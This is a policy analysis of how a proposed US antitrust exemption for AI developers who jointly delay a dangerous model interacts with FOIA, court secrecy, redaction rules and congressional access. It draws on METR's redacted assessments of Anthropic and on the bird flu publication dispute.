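The separate bill has made little visible progress. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026). At the end of July, the American Institute of Physics' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action after the bill's introduction. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the exemption has not become law by then through either the defense bill or the separate bill, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and A, B and C will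 have no exemption to claim when they want to start their delay in March.

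## Challenging secrecy through information requests and lawsuits

If the Collaboration Act becomes law, an outsider could request A, B and C's notice from the Justice Department under FOIA, or bring an antitrust suit against the developers and demand their copy. A judge could release much of the notice in the antitrust case, but could almost never release it in a FOIA case.

### What happens to a FOIA request

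Suppose the small security firm notices in March that none of the three developers sells the skill it wants, and asks the Antitrust Division under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for any notice the developers have sent. The division has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often take longer. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. That year, full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% and their backlogs grew by 27%, according to the federal FOIA ombudsman's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

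Officials first search for the record. They could find a one-page letter quickly, but a broad request can take months. In a 2026 suit against two immigration agencies, CBP initially found about 1.6 million potentially relevant records, and 116,779 after narrowing its search. ICE reported 11,103 pages. The judge's *Minute order* (2026) required the agencies to keep processing 1,000 pages a month, so ICE's pages alone would take at least eleven months.

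The officials then mark the passages they consider exempt and release the rest. They may withhold non-exempt passages only if these are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado applied this rule in a recent case. If A, B and C's ten-field filing were subject to ordinary FOIA rules, officials could black out the attack methods and release the dates.

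A requester whose request is refused can appeal within the department and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually go straight to court. The agency normally has to give the court a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case. The index lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it without revealing the contents, so that the requester can challenge the claims. The agency must prove that the exemption applies. The judge can read the records privately and order the agency to release any that it has wrongly withheld.

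Sometimes an agency refuses to confirm or deny that it has a record. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The Antitrust Division would probably answer the security firm this way, because saying that a notice exists but is exempt would confirm that the three developers had made an agreement.

### What a judge can check

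FOIA's exemptions generally permit, but don't require, agencies to withhold records (Congressional Research Service, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, 2020). To withhold a record, an agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Four exemptions could apply to a safety agreement, and they differ greatly in how much they leave for judges to decide.

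Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. Judges rarely overrule officials about the danger of a release, but they can ask whether the officials followed the rules for classification. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A customer who thought A, B and C were running a cartel could cite that last prohibition.

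Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency gets from outside the government. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing the information would cause its owner substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each food store received in food stamps. The Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A, B and C could easily show this for their test results. They would have more trouble showing it for the end date if their salespeople had been telling customers to expect the feature in July.

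Exemption 7 covers records compiled for law enforcement, but only if releasing them could cause one of six listed harms, such as interfering with a case or endangering someone's life. In 2014 a federal appeals court let an agency withhold maps of the land that would flood if dams on the Rio Grande failed. The Antitrust Division could make a similar argument for withholding information about a vulnerable pump controller. Its argument for withholding the developers' names would be much weaker, especially after it had decided not to sue them.

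Under Exemption 3, the judge decides only whether another statute qualifies as a secrecy law and whether it covers the record. Section 3(e) of the Collaboration Act would qualify and would cover almost any notice. The judge would not consider whether publication could hurt anyone or whether the danger had passed. No part of the notice could be separated and released either, because the clause covers everything the developers submit. The firm could argue that a dishonest notice isn't a notice under the Act, but a judge would probably refuse to hold an antitrust trial inside a FOIA case.

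| Exemption | What the agency must show | What a judge could still question about A, B and C's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | Officials classified it properly | Whether they followed the rules, and whether they can release some parts |
| 3: other statutes | A secrecy law covers it | Almost nothing under section 3(e) |
| 4: business secrets | The owner keeps it private | Whether the developers have told customers, and what harm release would do |
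| 7: law enforcement | Release could cause a listed harm | Whether the harm is likely and still current |

Secrecy laws of this kind are common. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 256 statutes that agencies cited under Exemption 3 in fiscal years 2010 to 2019. According to GAO's *Freedom of Information Act* (2021), 91 agencies cited these statutes more than 525,000 times, and courts had confirmed 81 of them as valid grounds for withholding. Agencies' annual use of the statutes more than doubled between 2012 and 2019, while the number of requests they processed rose by 32%.

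These totals don't measure abuse. A third of the uses involved a law on visa records, and the next largest share involved tax returns. Two employment discrimination statutes have exactly 24,752 uses each, presumably because officials cite them together, so some refusals are counted twice. GAO's count ends in 2019, when agencies processed nearly 878,000 requests. They processed 1,635,055 in 2025, so their use of Exemption 3 has probably grown since.

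Requesters occasionally obtain some information. A statute protects any information about the National Security Agency's "activities". Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst, sued over inspector general reports that criticized Trailblazer, one of the agency's failed programs. In *How broken is FOIA?*, Eddington (2021) described more than three years of litigation in which the main success he reported was the release of one budget figure. He already knew roughly what the reports contained because he had read them as a congressional adviser, an advantage the security firm would not have.

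### The objections of 2012

Open-government groups fought similar wording when the Senate considered two cybersecurity bills in 2012. One of them, S. 2151, would have required officials to withhold all "voluntarily shared information" that companies gave to federal cybersecurity centers. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote to senators with more than 30 other groups, including library associations and newspaper editors. They argued that FOIA already protected much of the sensitive information, that the public might need some of the rest for its own safety, and that withholding it would leave people unable to judge whether the government was dealing with the threats. The groups were willing to accept a secrecy clause on critical infrastructure if senators narrowed it and protected whistleblowers.

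Supporters of FOIA exemption clauses reply that companies won't share information without them, and Congress reasoned the same way when it passed the 2015 cybersecurity law. When the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that law's protections expire. But the official was defending the whole law, including its protection from lawsuits, so the remark doesn't show how much the FOIA clause matters.

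The argument is weaker for antitrust notices, because A, B and C would get protection from treble damages in return. They might still release their models rather than publish a notice full of test results, and the public would then bear the risk. But that is a reason to withhold only the test results, not the names and dates. FOIA also protects business secrets better now than it did in 2012, because of *Argus Leader*.

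### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

A current case shows how the government defends AI secrecy under existing law, though it concerns the government's own arrangements with developers rather than an agreement between competitors. President Trump's June 2026 order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for 30-day reviews of new frontier models, under which "trusted partners" could also get early access. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said in August that the framework was complete. Officials did not publish it, and one acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean they would "broadcast" it to everyone.

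Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sent FOIA requests on 7 August to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says the requests sought the framework's text, the participants, the terms for joining, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The group did not ask for the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers.

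Protect Democracy asked for fast processing because new models were already going through the review. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer within the 10 days the law allows for such a request, and the science office asked the group to resubmit its request by other means. On 1 September, the group sued all four in the federal court in Washington. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster processing. Eight days later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of policy groups, urged the President to release the framework voluntarily.

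The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Protect Democracy narrowed its request from six categories of records to four. On 30 October, ONCD sent a letter and a Vaughn index on behalf of all four agencies. They had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which Protect Democracy posted online:

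| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 5 protects the government's internal deliberations and legal advice, so it probably covers a draft order that officials discussed with government lawyers. A finished policy is usually not a deliberation, so the agencies may have to rely on a separate privilege for presidential communications to withhold the framework under this exemption.

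The claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. A judge can ask whether the official was wrong or whether the agencies classified the document later, which the 2009 order allows under a senior official's direction.

Exemption 3 also looks doubtful. The agencies rely on the 2015 cyber law's protection for shared threat information, but officials wrote the framework, and the trusted partners come from the developers' customer lists. Neither is obviously threat information, although the framework might include some. Protect Democracy can make this argument only because the 2015 clause is limited to certain kinds of information, and could not make it against section 3(e).

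The agencies' search can also be challenged. Protect Democracy asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, but Bot Mutiny found no matching record in the index. The agencies may never have written the terms down, or they may have looked in the wrong places.

Agencies have good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. The Next Web points out that sophisticated adversaries would learn from a published framework what the government does and does not check. This risk could justify withholding a list of tests, but it hardly justifies withholding the legal authority for conducting them. The agencies have a better case for withholding the trusted partners' names, which might help thieves choose whom to attack.

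Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. Even with a lawsuit and a motion to speed up the process, twelve weeks passed between the request and the index. If the security firm had requested A, B and C's notice on 1 March and moved just as fast, it would have received an index but no documents on 24 May, five weeks before the delay ends on 28 June.

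### Learning of the agreement in an antitrust suit

An antitrust suit gives the firm a better chance of seeing the notice, but the firm must first convince a judge that an agreement plausibly exists. Plaintiffs normally receive no documents from defendants until their complaint passes this test. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have decided this independently. Three developers that lack the same feature could likewise have each decided independently to leave it out.

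The firm would need another clue. An employee might talk, or a salesperson might tell a customer that "we've all agreed to wait". The equipment makers whom A, B and C warned privately might mention the delay. A publicly traded developer might have to warn investors that an important product would be late, and they would ask why. Section 3(e) wouldn't stop any of them from speaking.

A, B and C would do best to start by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint for not showing an agreement, because they would not have to say yet whether they had one. If the judge refused, they would have to file an answer that admits or denies each allegation and states any affirmative defenses, including the exemption. They would find it hard to deny an agreement that they had reported to the Justice Department.

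Both sides would then have to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Under the U.S. Senate text, developers who claim the exemption have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose "by a preponderance of the evidence", which means that both are more likely than not. They would need at least:

- the notice, and proof that they sent it before the delay began;
- the test results that led them to act;
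- records of how they chose the restraint and its length;
- witnesses who can explain those choices under oath.

The firm could also demand documents that A, B and C would rather not produce. A sales forecast that counted on higher prices during the delay would suggest that the agreement had another purpose, as would an email in which an engineer asked why 60 days wouldn't be enough. If the developers argued that they had acted in good faith because their lawyers approved the agreement, they might also have to reveal the lawyers' advice, which normally stays private.

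An exemption from FOIA does not by itself protect a document from discovery in a lawsuit. Anybody can make a FOIA request, but a plaintiff seeking discovery has to show that the document is relevant, and the judge can limit who sees it and what they may do with it.

### Protective orders and sealed evidence

Judges often impose these limits through a protective order. A developer might mark ordinary business plans "confidential" and test results "attorneys' eyes only". The other side's outside lawyers and approved experts could then read the test results, but its managers could not. If D were the plaintiff, this would stop its engineers from learning the others' detection methods. For the most dangerous material, the judge could require the experts to work on an offline computer in a locked room. Anyone who broke the order could face penalties for contempt of court.

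Protective orders can't fully prevent leaks. Approved experts might later work for a competitor, and criminals can hack law firms. A court order also does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Developers should therefore not have to produce working attack instructions if a summary and a neutral expert's opinion would settle the question.

The rules on secrecy are stricter once the parties use a document to argue the case, because the public has a right to see what a court bases its decision on. In the federal courts of California, where the four chatbot subscribers sued in September 2026, a party must usually give "compelling reasons" to seal evidence that bears on the merits. It isn't enough that both sides want secrecy or that the contents are embarrassing. The judge is supposed to seal only what needs protection, and the parties file a redacted copy for the public.

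If A, B and C relied on their notice, the judge would probably seal the name of the vulnerable pump controller but publish the dates and the restraint, because the written decision would be hard to follow without them. The developers might argue that Congress wanted the whole notice to stay secret, but section 3(e) protects what the Justice Department holds, and courts are not subject to FOIA. A judge could therefore publish most of the notice in an antitrust case, even though a judge in a FOIA case could not release any of it.

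This works less well if the government has classified the test evidence. The government could ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret, even though it was not a party to the case. The firm's lawyers would then not see it at all. If A, B and C could not defend themselves fairly without the evidence, the judge might dismiss the case. The customers would then lose without a ruling on whether the delay was justified.

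## Redacted filings and public summaries

Section 3(e) of the Collaboration Act would not let the Justice Department publish even the harmless parts of a notice. Congress could instead tell the department to publish each notice with the dangerous passages removed, or to publish a short summary. AI companies already release safety documents in both forms, and how much outsiders can learn from them depends heavily on who decides what to leave out.

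### How a redaction procedure works

The developers would normally propose the cuts, because they know best which details an attacker could use. They would send the department a complete copy and a second copy with their cuts marked. They also know which details would embarrass them, so the law needs a standard for what they may remove. "Confidential" is a poor standard because companies can apply it to almost anything. A better standard would make them explain who could misuse each passage, and how. A, B and C could easily do this for the method of attacking the pump controller, but not for the date on which A discovered the problem.

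Someone who did not make the redactions must then check them. An antitrust lawyer can tell that a sales forecast would not help a hacker, but would need a technical agency's help to judge a test log. The reviewer should also be independent of the companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted an incident from its August 2026 risk report and had its own model, Claude, judge it. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, could have demanded an outside audit of the report but had not.

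The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has tried checking redactions before publication and, more recently, after it. Public companies must file their important contracts where investors can read them. Until 2019, a company that wanted to leave out some terms had to send the SEC the full contract and ask permission. If the staff agreed, they set an expiry date for the permission. Companies can now make most of these redactions without asking first, but they must put a notice on the first page and brackets where text is missing. The staff can later demand the full version and make the company restore passages.

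Reviewing the redactions after publication would suit a delay of 120 days. The department could publish the developers' redacted copy within days and review it over the following weeks. If A, B and C removed too much in March, officials could restore it in April, but they could not take back an attack method they had published by mistake.

Each redaction should be labeled with the reason for it, such as "method of attack" or "business secret", so that Developer D can object if the reason doesn't fit. Permission to withhold a passage should lapse unless an official finds that the reason still holds.

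Even a well-chosen redaction can fail to hide the text it covers. In 2023, during the FTC's case against Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision, somebody blacked out Sony's confidential figures with a marker pen, but readers of the scanned pages could still make out what two of Sony's games had cost to develop. The width of a black bar can also reveal the word beneath it, for example if only three manufacturers make the equipment in question and one has a much shorter name than the others.

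### Black bars and summaries

Redaction leaves the rest of the parties' wording intact and lets readers see where something is missing, whereas a public summary is a new text. Suppose the test evidence in A, B and C's filing includes this sentence, with invented figures: "Model A took control of the pump controller in 31 of 50 attempts." A redacted version might read "Model A took control of [removed] in [removed] of 50 attempts." A summary might say that the model "can reliably attack a common type of industrial equipment".

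A public summary gives customers a better idea of the danger than a redacted filing does, and it hides the missing details better because it has no visible gaps to attract attention. For example, in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, one entry reads only "Appendix redacted". The next entry is about the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. A thief might guess, perhaps wrongly, that the redacted appendix is also about security.

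But readers of a summary also can't see what it leaves out, and its author can make mistakes or choose flattering words. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research. In summarizing a survey of its staff, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low, and agreed with that conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report.

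Information left out of a summary can also escape the review that a redaction would get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, although it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate. Redacting the evidence visibly would have made that question harder to miss.

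The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was probably true, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two.

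The line mattered because Anthropic used a doubling of its pace as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. An antitrust agency could reduce this problem by writing the summary itself, or by making the developers sign theirs and comparing it with the full filing. It should check numbers near a threshold most carefully, such as a test score that barely triggers a delay.

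### What the AI laws require

California already has redaction rules for AI safety documents. *California SB 53* became law on 29 September 2025, according to BillTrack50, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that summarizes their assessment of those risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, or to comply with other laws.

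A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the removed text for five years. Both duties would be easy to copy into an antitrust law. Customers could then see from the stated reasons whether the information was withheld to keep it from attackers or from competitors, and the stored text would be available if somebody sued.

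No official has to approve the redactions, however, and the law sets no expiry date for them. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but would first have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified. Developers have little reason to fear a penalty if their stated justifications sound plausible.

California treats reports of serious safety incidents differently. Developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request them under the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but according to Goodwin (2025) they must first consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. From 2027, the office must also publish an annual report that combines the incidents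 and leaves out the developers' names. This will help the public follow trends, but a customer couldn't use a similar report on antitrust filings to work out which companies had agreed to withhold a product.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The bill the legislature originally passed would have given the state attorney general more access to developers' safety plans. A developer could have removed trade secrets and dangerous details from the public version of its plan, but the attorney general could have requested a copy with only the cuts that federal law required and compared the two versions without suing first.

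Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with chemical weapons or loss of control. The office gets the full text from the start, except for redactions required by national security laws. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

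The code has been available since July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every developer that sells such models in Europe. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The main advantage over California's system is that an official who already has the full report can check the summary against it. But the code doesn't require the AI Office to publish the results, so readers of a summary can't tell whether anyone has checked it.

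These rules would not make A, B and C publish their agreement, because they cover only each developer's own models and safety practices. But the public reports they require might still be useful to compare with the companies' filings. If A told the Justice Department in March 2027 that its new model endangered waterworks, but its public risk report for the same model did not mention infrastructure, customers would have good reason to ask which document was wrong.

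### The missing evidence in METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best recent example of a redacted AI safety document. METR had unusually deep access and spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

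Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, but it could not overrule them. It also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide, so even a duty to explain each redaction has limits.

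METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence that readers can check. METR published an analysis of a combined benchmark score, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

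A reader can dispute those figures, but they were only part of METR's case. According to Bot Mutiny, the table of evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly includes:

- key intermediate measures;
- estimates of algorithmic progress;
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Some of METR's conclusions are therefore much harder to test than others. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but outsiders can't see some of the evidence it used to rule out other explanations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from the assessment that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He wanted fewer redactions, though he preferred a redacted report to none.

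Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the cuts left outsiders less able to verify METR's findings. He defended them by saying that the missing information had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. This could be a safety reason as well as a business one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had cited both usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information, and had listed compute and training information under the second. Readers of the November assessment can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular cut.

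Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company refused on 4 December, again because publication could help other developers. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercial details from the public, but not from a committee that would keep them confidential, and asked for a private copy by 11 December. His distinction is a good one, because the need to keep information from competitors seldom justifies withholding it from everybody.

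METR's statement about the redactions is still valuable, as a comparison with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows. In that report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can tell from these two statements alone which report requires more trust. According to Webull, Anthropic's policy for its own risk reports now also requires it to disclose any redactions. An antitrust agency could publish a similar statement about redactions with every filing at almost no risk.

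An outside reviewer can also judge whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on sabotage risk. METR (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. This is reassuring, but METR depends on the companies for access, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticizing redactions could affect whether companies grant it access again. One member of METR's team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. For an evaluation of another model, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. An official with a legal right to see the full filing would be freer to object to redactions.

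### What companies remove from their contracts

Redacted contracts in securities filings provide evidence from far more companies. Boone, Floros and Johnson, in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), found that almost 40% of companies going public redacted something from their filings. These companies also tended to sell their shares for less than investors were soon willing to pay on the market. Investors seem to have wanted a discount because they could not fully examine what they were buying.

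That discount suggests many of the redactions were made in good faith, since a company would not accept a lower price without a reason. In *Redacted Disclosure* (2006), Verrecchia and Weber found that companies in more competitive industries redacted more, as one would expect if they were protecting business secrets. Shares in companies that redacted also cost more to trade, another sign that investors noticed the gaps.

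Other companies appear to have hidden bad news. Bao, Kim and Su tested this in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (2022). They measured how heavily traders were betting against each company, after allowing for the usual reasons to do so, and treated heavy betting as a sign of bad news that managers had not disclosed. Companies that traders bet against more heavily were more likely to ask the SEC for permission to redact, and those that did so went on to perform worse and to suffer sudden falls in their share price more often. The link was stronger where managers faced less risk of a lawsuit and less outside monitoring.

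These studies do not show how often companies over-redact. The 40% counts every company that cut anything, including those with good reasons, and the evidence on bad news is a correlation. But the companies in the 2022 study had to ask the SEC before redacting, and they could remove only information that was not material to investors. If some hid bad news anyway, review by officials who see the full text does not reliably prevent abuse. Such review probably works even less well when the officials have hundreds of contracts to read and no expert knowledge of the business.

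There would be far fewer safety filings than securities filings, so officials could read each one closely. But an investor who dislikes a gap in a securities filing can offer less for the shares, while the security firm that wants A, B and C's withheld capability has no such bargaining power and can only complain if all three suppliers publish the same vague filing.

### The bird flu papers

Business secrets are relatively easy to redact because few outsiders need them. Redaction is much harder when the same details would help both attackers and defenders, as two teams of virologists discovered in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

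In December 2011, the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised the journals to publish the main findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The government asked the authors and journals to comply, but could not order them to.

The omitted details were also useful for defense, because health officials in countries with bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for in samples from sick poultry. *Science* therefore made its cooperation depend on a government plan for giving the details to responsible researchers who asked for them. Nobody set up such a system, which would have required deciding who qualified in every country with infected birds and stopping thousands of recipients from passing the details on.

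Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay. They did not think a system for selective access could be ready soon. In March the American board considered revised versions that explained the risks and benefits more fully. It changed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June.

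The reversal shows that a redaction may not last if people with a legitimate need for the missing details have no other way to get them. The danger may still have been real, and a third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. The cuts would also have come late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other virologists knew the experiment was possible.

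A, B and C have an easier problem, because the maker of the pump controller probably has a list of the waterworks that bought it and can warn them directly. Before it approves the cuts, the department should still ask who needs the removed passages and how they will get them. Otherwise, a utility that was never warned will have a strong argument for publishing everything.

### What a rival could contest in a redacted filing

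Suppose the department removes the test evidence and the safeguards from A, B and C's filing, as well as the list of weaknesses in the conditions for ending the delay. Developer D's lawyers then read the rest.

| D's objection | What D can use | What D can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is exaggerated | Tests of its own model on similar equipment | How the others ran their tests, and how often the attacks succeeded |
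| 120 days is too long | The 90 days that software makers usually get for repairs | Whether this equipment takes longer to fix |
| The restraint is too broad | The stated restraint and risk category | Whether a narrower safeguard would have worked |
| The auditor is too friendly | The auditor's name and other clients | What the auditor has found |
| The members are gaining an unfair advantage | The fact that they share detection methods | Whether the methods are any good |

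D can do more with this than a customer could, because it builds models. If D tests its new model and finds that it can almost never hack industrial equipment, D has some evidence that the danger is exaggerated, although the others' models may be better at hacking. D should run the test on an isolated network and could show the results to the Antitrust Division privately.

D's weakest point is the third row, because D would have to know which alternatives the developers considered. A short summary could tell it without helping an attacker:

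> Each model took control of widely used industrial equipment in more than half of our attempts, and an outside laboratory repeated the tests. We considered selling the capability only to utilities and security firms whose identities we had checked, but rejected this because we could not check enough of them before June.

D could now argue that Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, so A, B and C could do something similar. The security firm could offer to prove its identity at once. Neither needs to know the pump controller's name or how the attack works. An attacker would learn that the models succeed more than half the time. This is a small risk, and the department could use a vaguer phrase if the technical agency objected.

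The summary is useful only if it is true. If the models had succeeded once in 200 attempts and the three developers wanted four months without competition, their filing would look the same as an honest one after the department blacked out the test evidence. With a summary, they would have to sign a false statement, which an official with the test log could catch in a few minutes. D could test its own model all spring and still not prove that they had lied.

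## Confidential reports to Congress and to independent reviewers

Congress could let its own committees or outside experts read A, B and C's full filing, along with the antitrust agency. The committees or experts could then check the work of both the agency and the developers without publishing the dangerous parts.

### What Congress is entitled to see

FOIA's exemptions apply to requests from the public, but under its special access rule the act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". An agency therefore can't cite Exemption 3 to refuse a committee's request. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that the rule leaves open whether the executive could rely on other grounds, such as executive privilege.

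Courts and officials disagree about who counts as Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) describes *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), in which a federal appeals court held that the rule also covers individual members acting in their official capacity, because every member takes part in making laws. The Justice Department thinks the rule covers only the two chambers, their committees, and members who chair a committee or are authorized by one. It advises agencies to give other members' requests "sympathetic consideration". If a town with a vulnerable waterworks asked its representative to get A, B and C's notice, the department could treat the representative like any other requester and refuse.

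The law on merger filings avoids part of this dispute. Companies planning a large merger must send business documents to the FTC and the Justice Department, and normally must wait 30 days before merging. The filings are exempt from FOIA, and officials may make them public only as far as they are relevant to a court case or agency proceeding. But under the same subsection, these limits are not meant to keep the filings from either house of Congress or an authorized committee. When the agencies end the waiting period early, they must announce this in the Federal Register, so the public learns that they have looked at the merger but doesn't see the documents.

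An agency may withhold confidential reports from anyone the law doesn't name as a recipient. In 1984 four state attorneys general asked the FTC for filings about Texaco's purchase of Getty Oil. The FTC refused because the merger law's confidentiality rule makes an exception for Congress but not for the states, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*.

The special access rule would not guarantee a committee access to notices under the Collaboration Act, because section 3(e) separately limits the use of those notices to injunctions. The sponsors could fix this by copying one sentence from the merger law. The U.S. Code has a similar sentence for documents the FTC collects in its investigations. For certificates that protect exporters from antitrust suits, the Code's *Disclosure of information* section lets officials disclose an exporter's otherwise confidential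 business information when Congress or a committee asks.

### Lists, annexes and urgent notices

A committee that doesn't know about an agreement won't ask for the filing, so some laws require officials to report without being asked. The 1993 law required the Attorney General to send lists of joint ventures to both Judiciary Committees every year for six years, according to the U.S. Code (1994). Such a list can show that companies are using an exemption more often or for new purposes. But an annual list would arrive too late for most short agreements. Congress might not read about A, B and C's delay until early 2028.

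A reporting duty can also expire before the law it covers. The FTC's duty to report to Congress each year on merger filings ended in May 2000, though the agencies have continued to publish a report. Congress could avoid this by making the exemption and the reporting duty expire on the same day.

Officials can put a report's sensitive details in a classified annex. Congress handles the intelligence budget similarly, passing a public act and putting the detailed amounts in a classified schedule. Members of Congress may read classified material because of their office, but the staff they would usually rely on to explain a test log need security clearances. Officials would also be tempted to move embarrassing facts into the annex, so the law should specify what belongs in the public part of the report.

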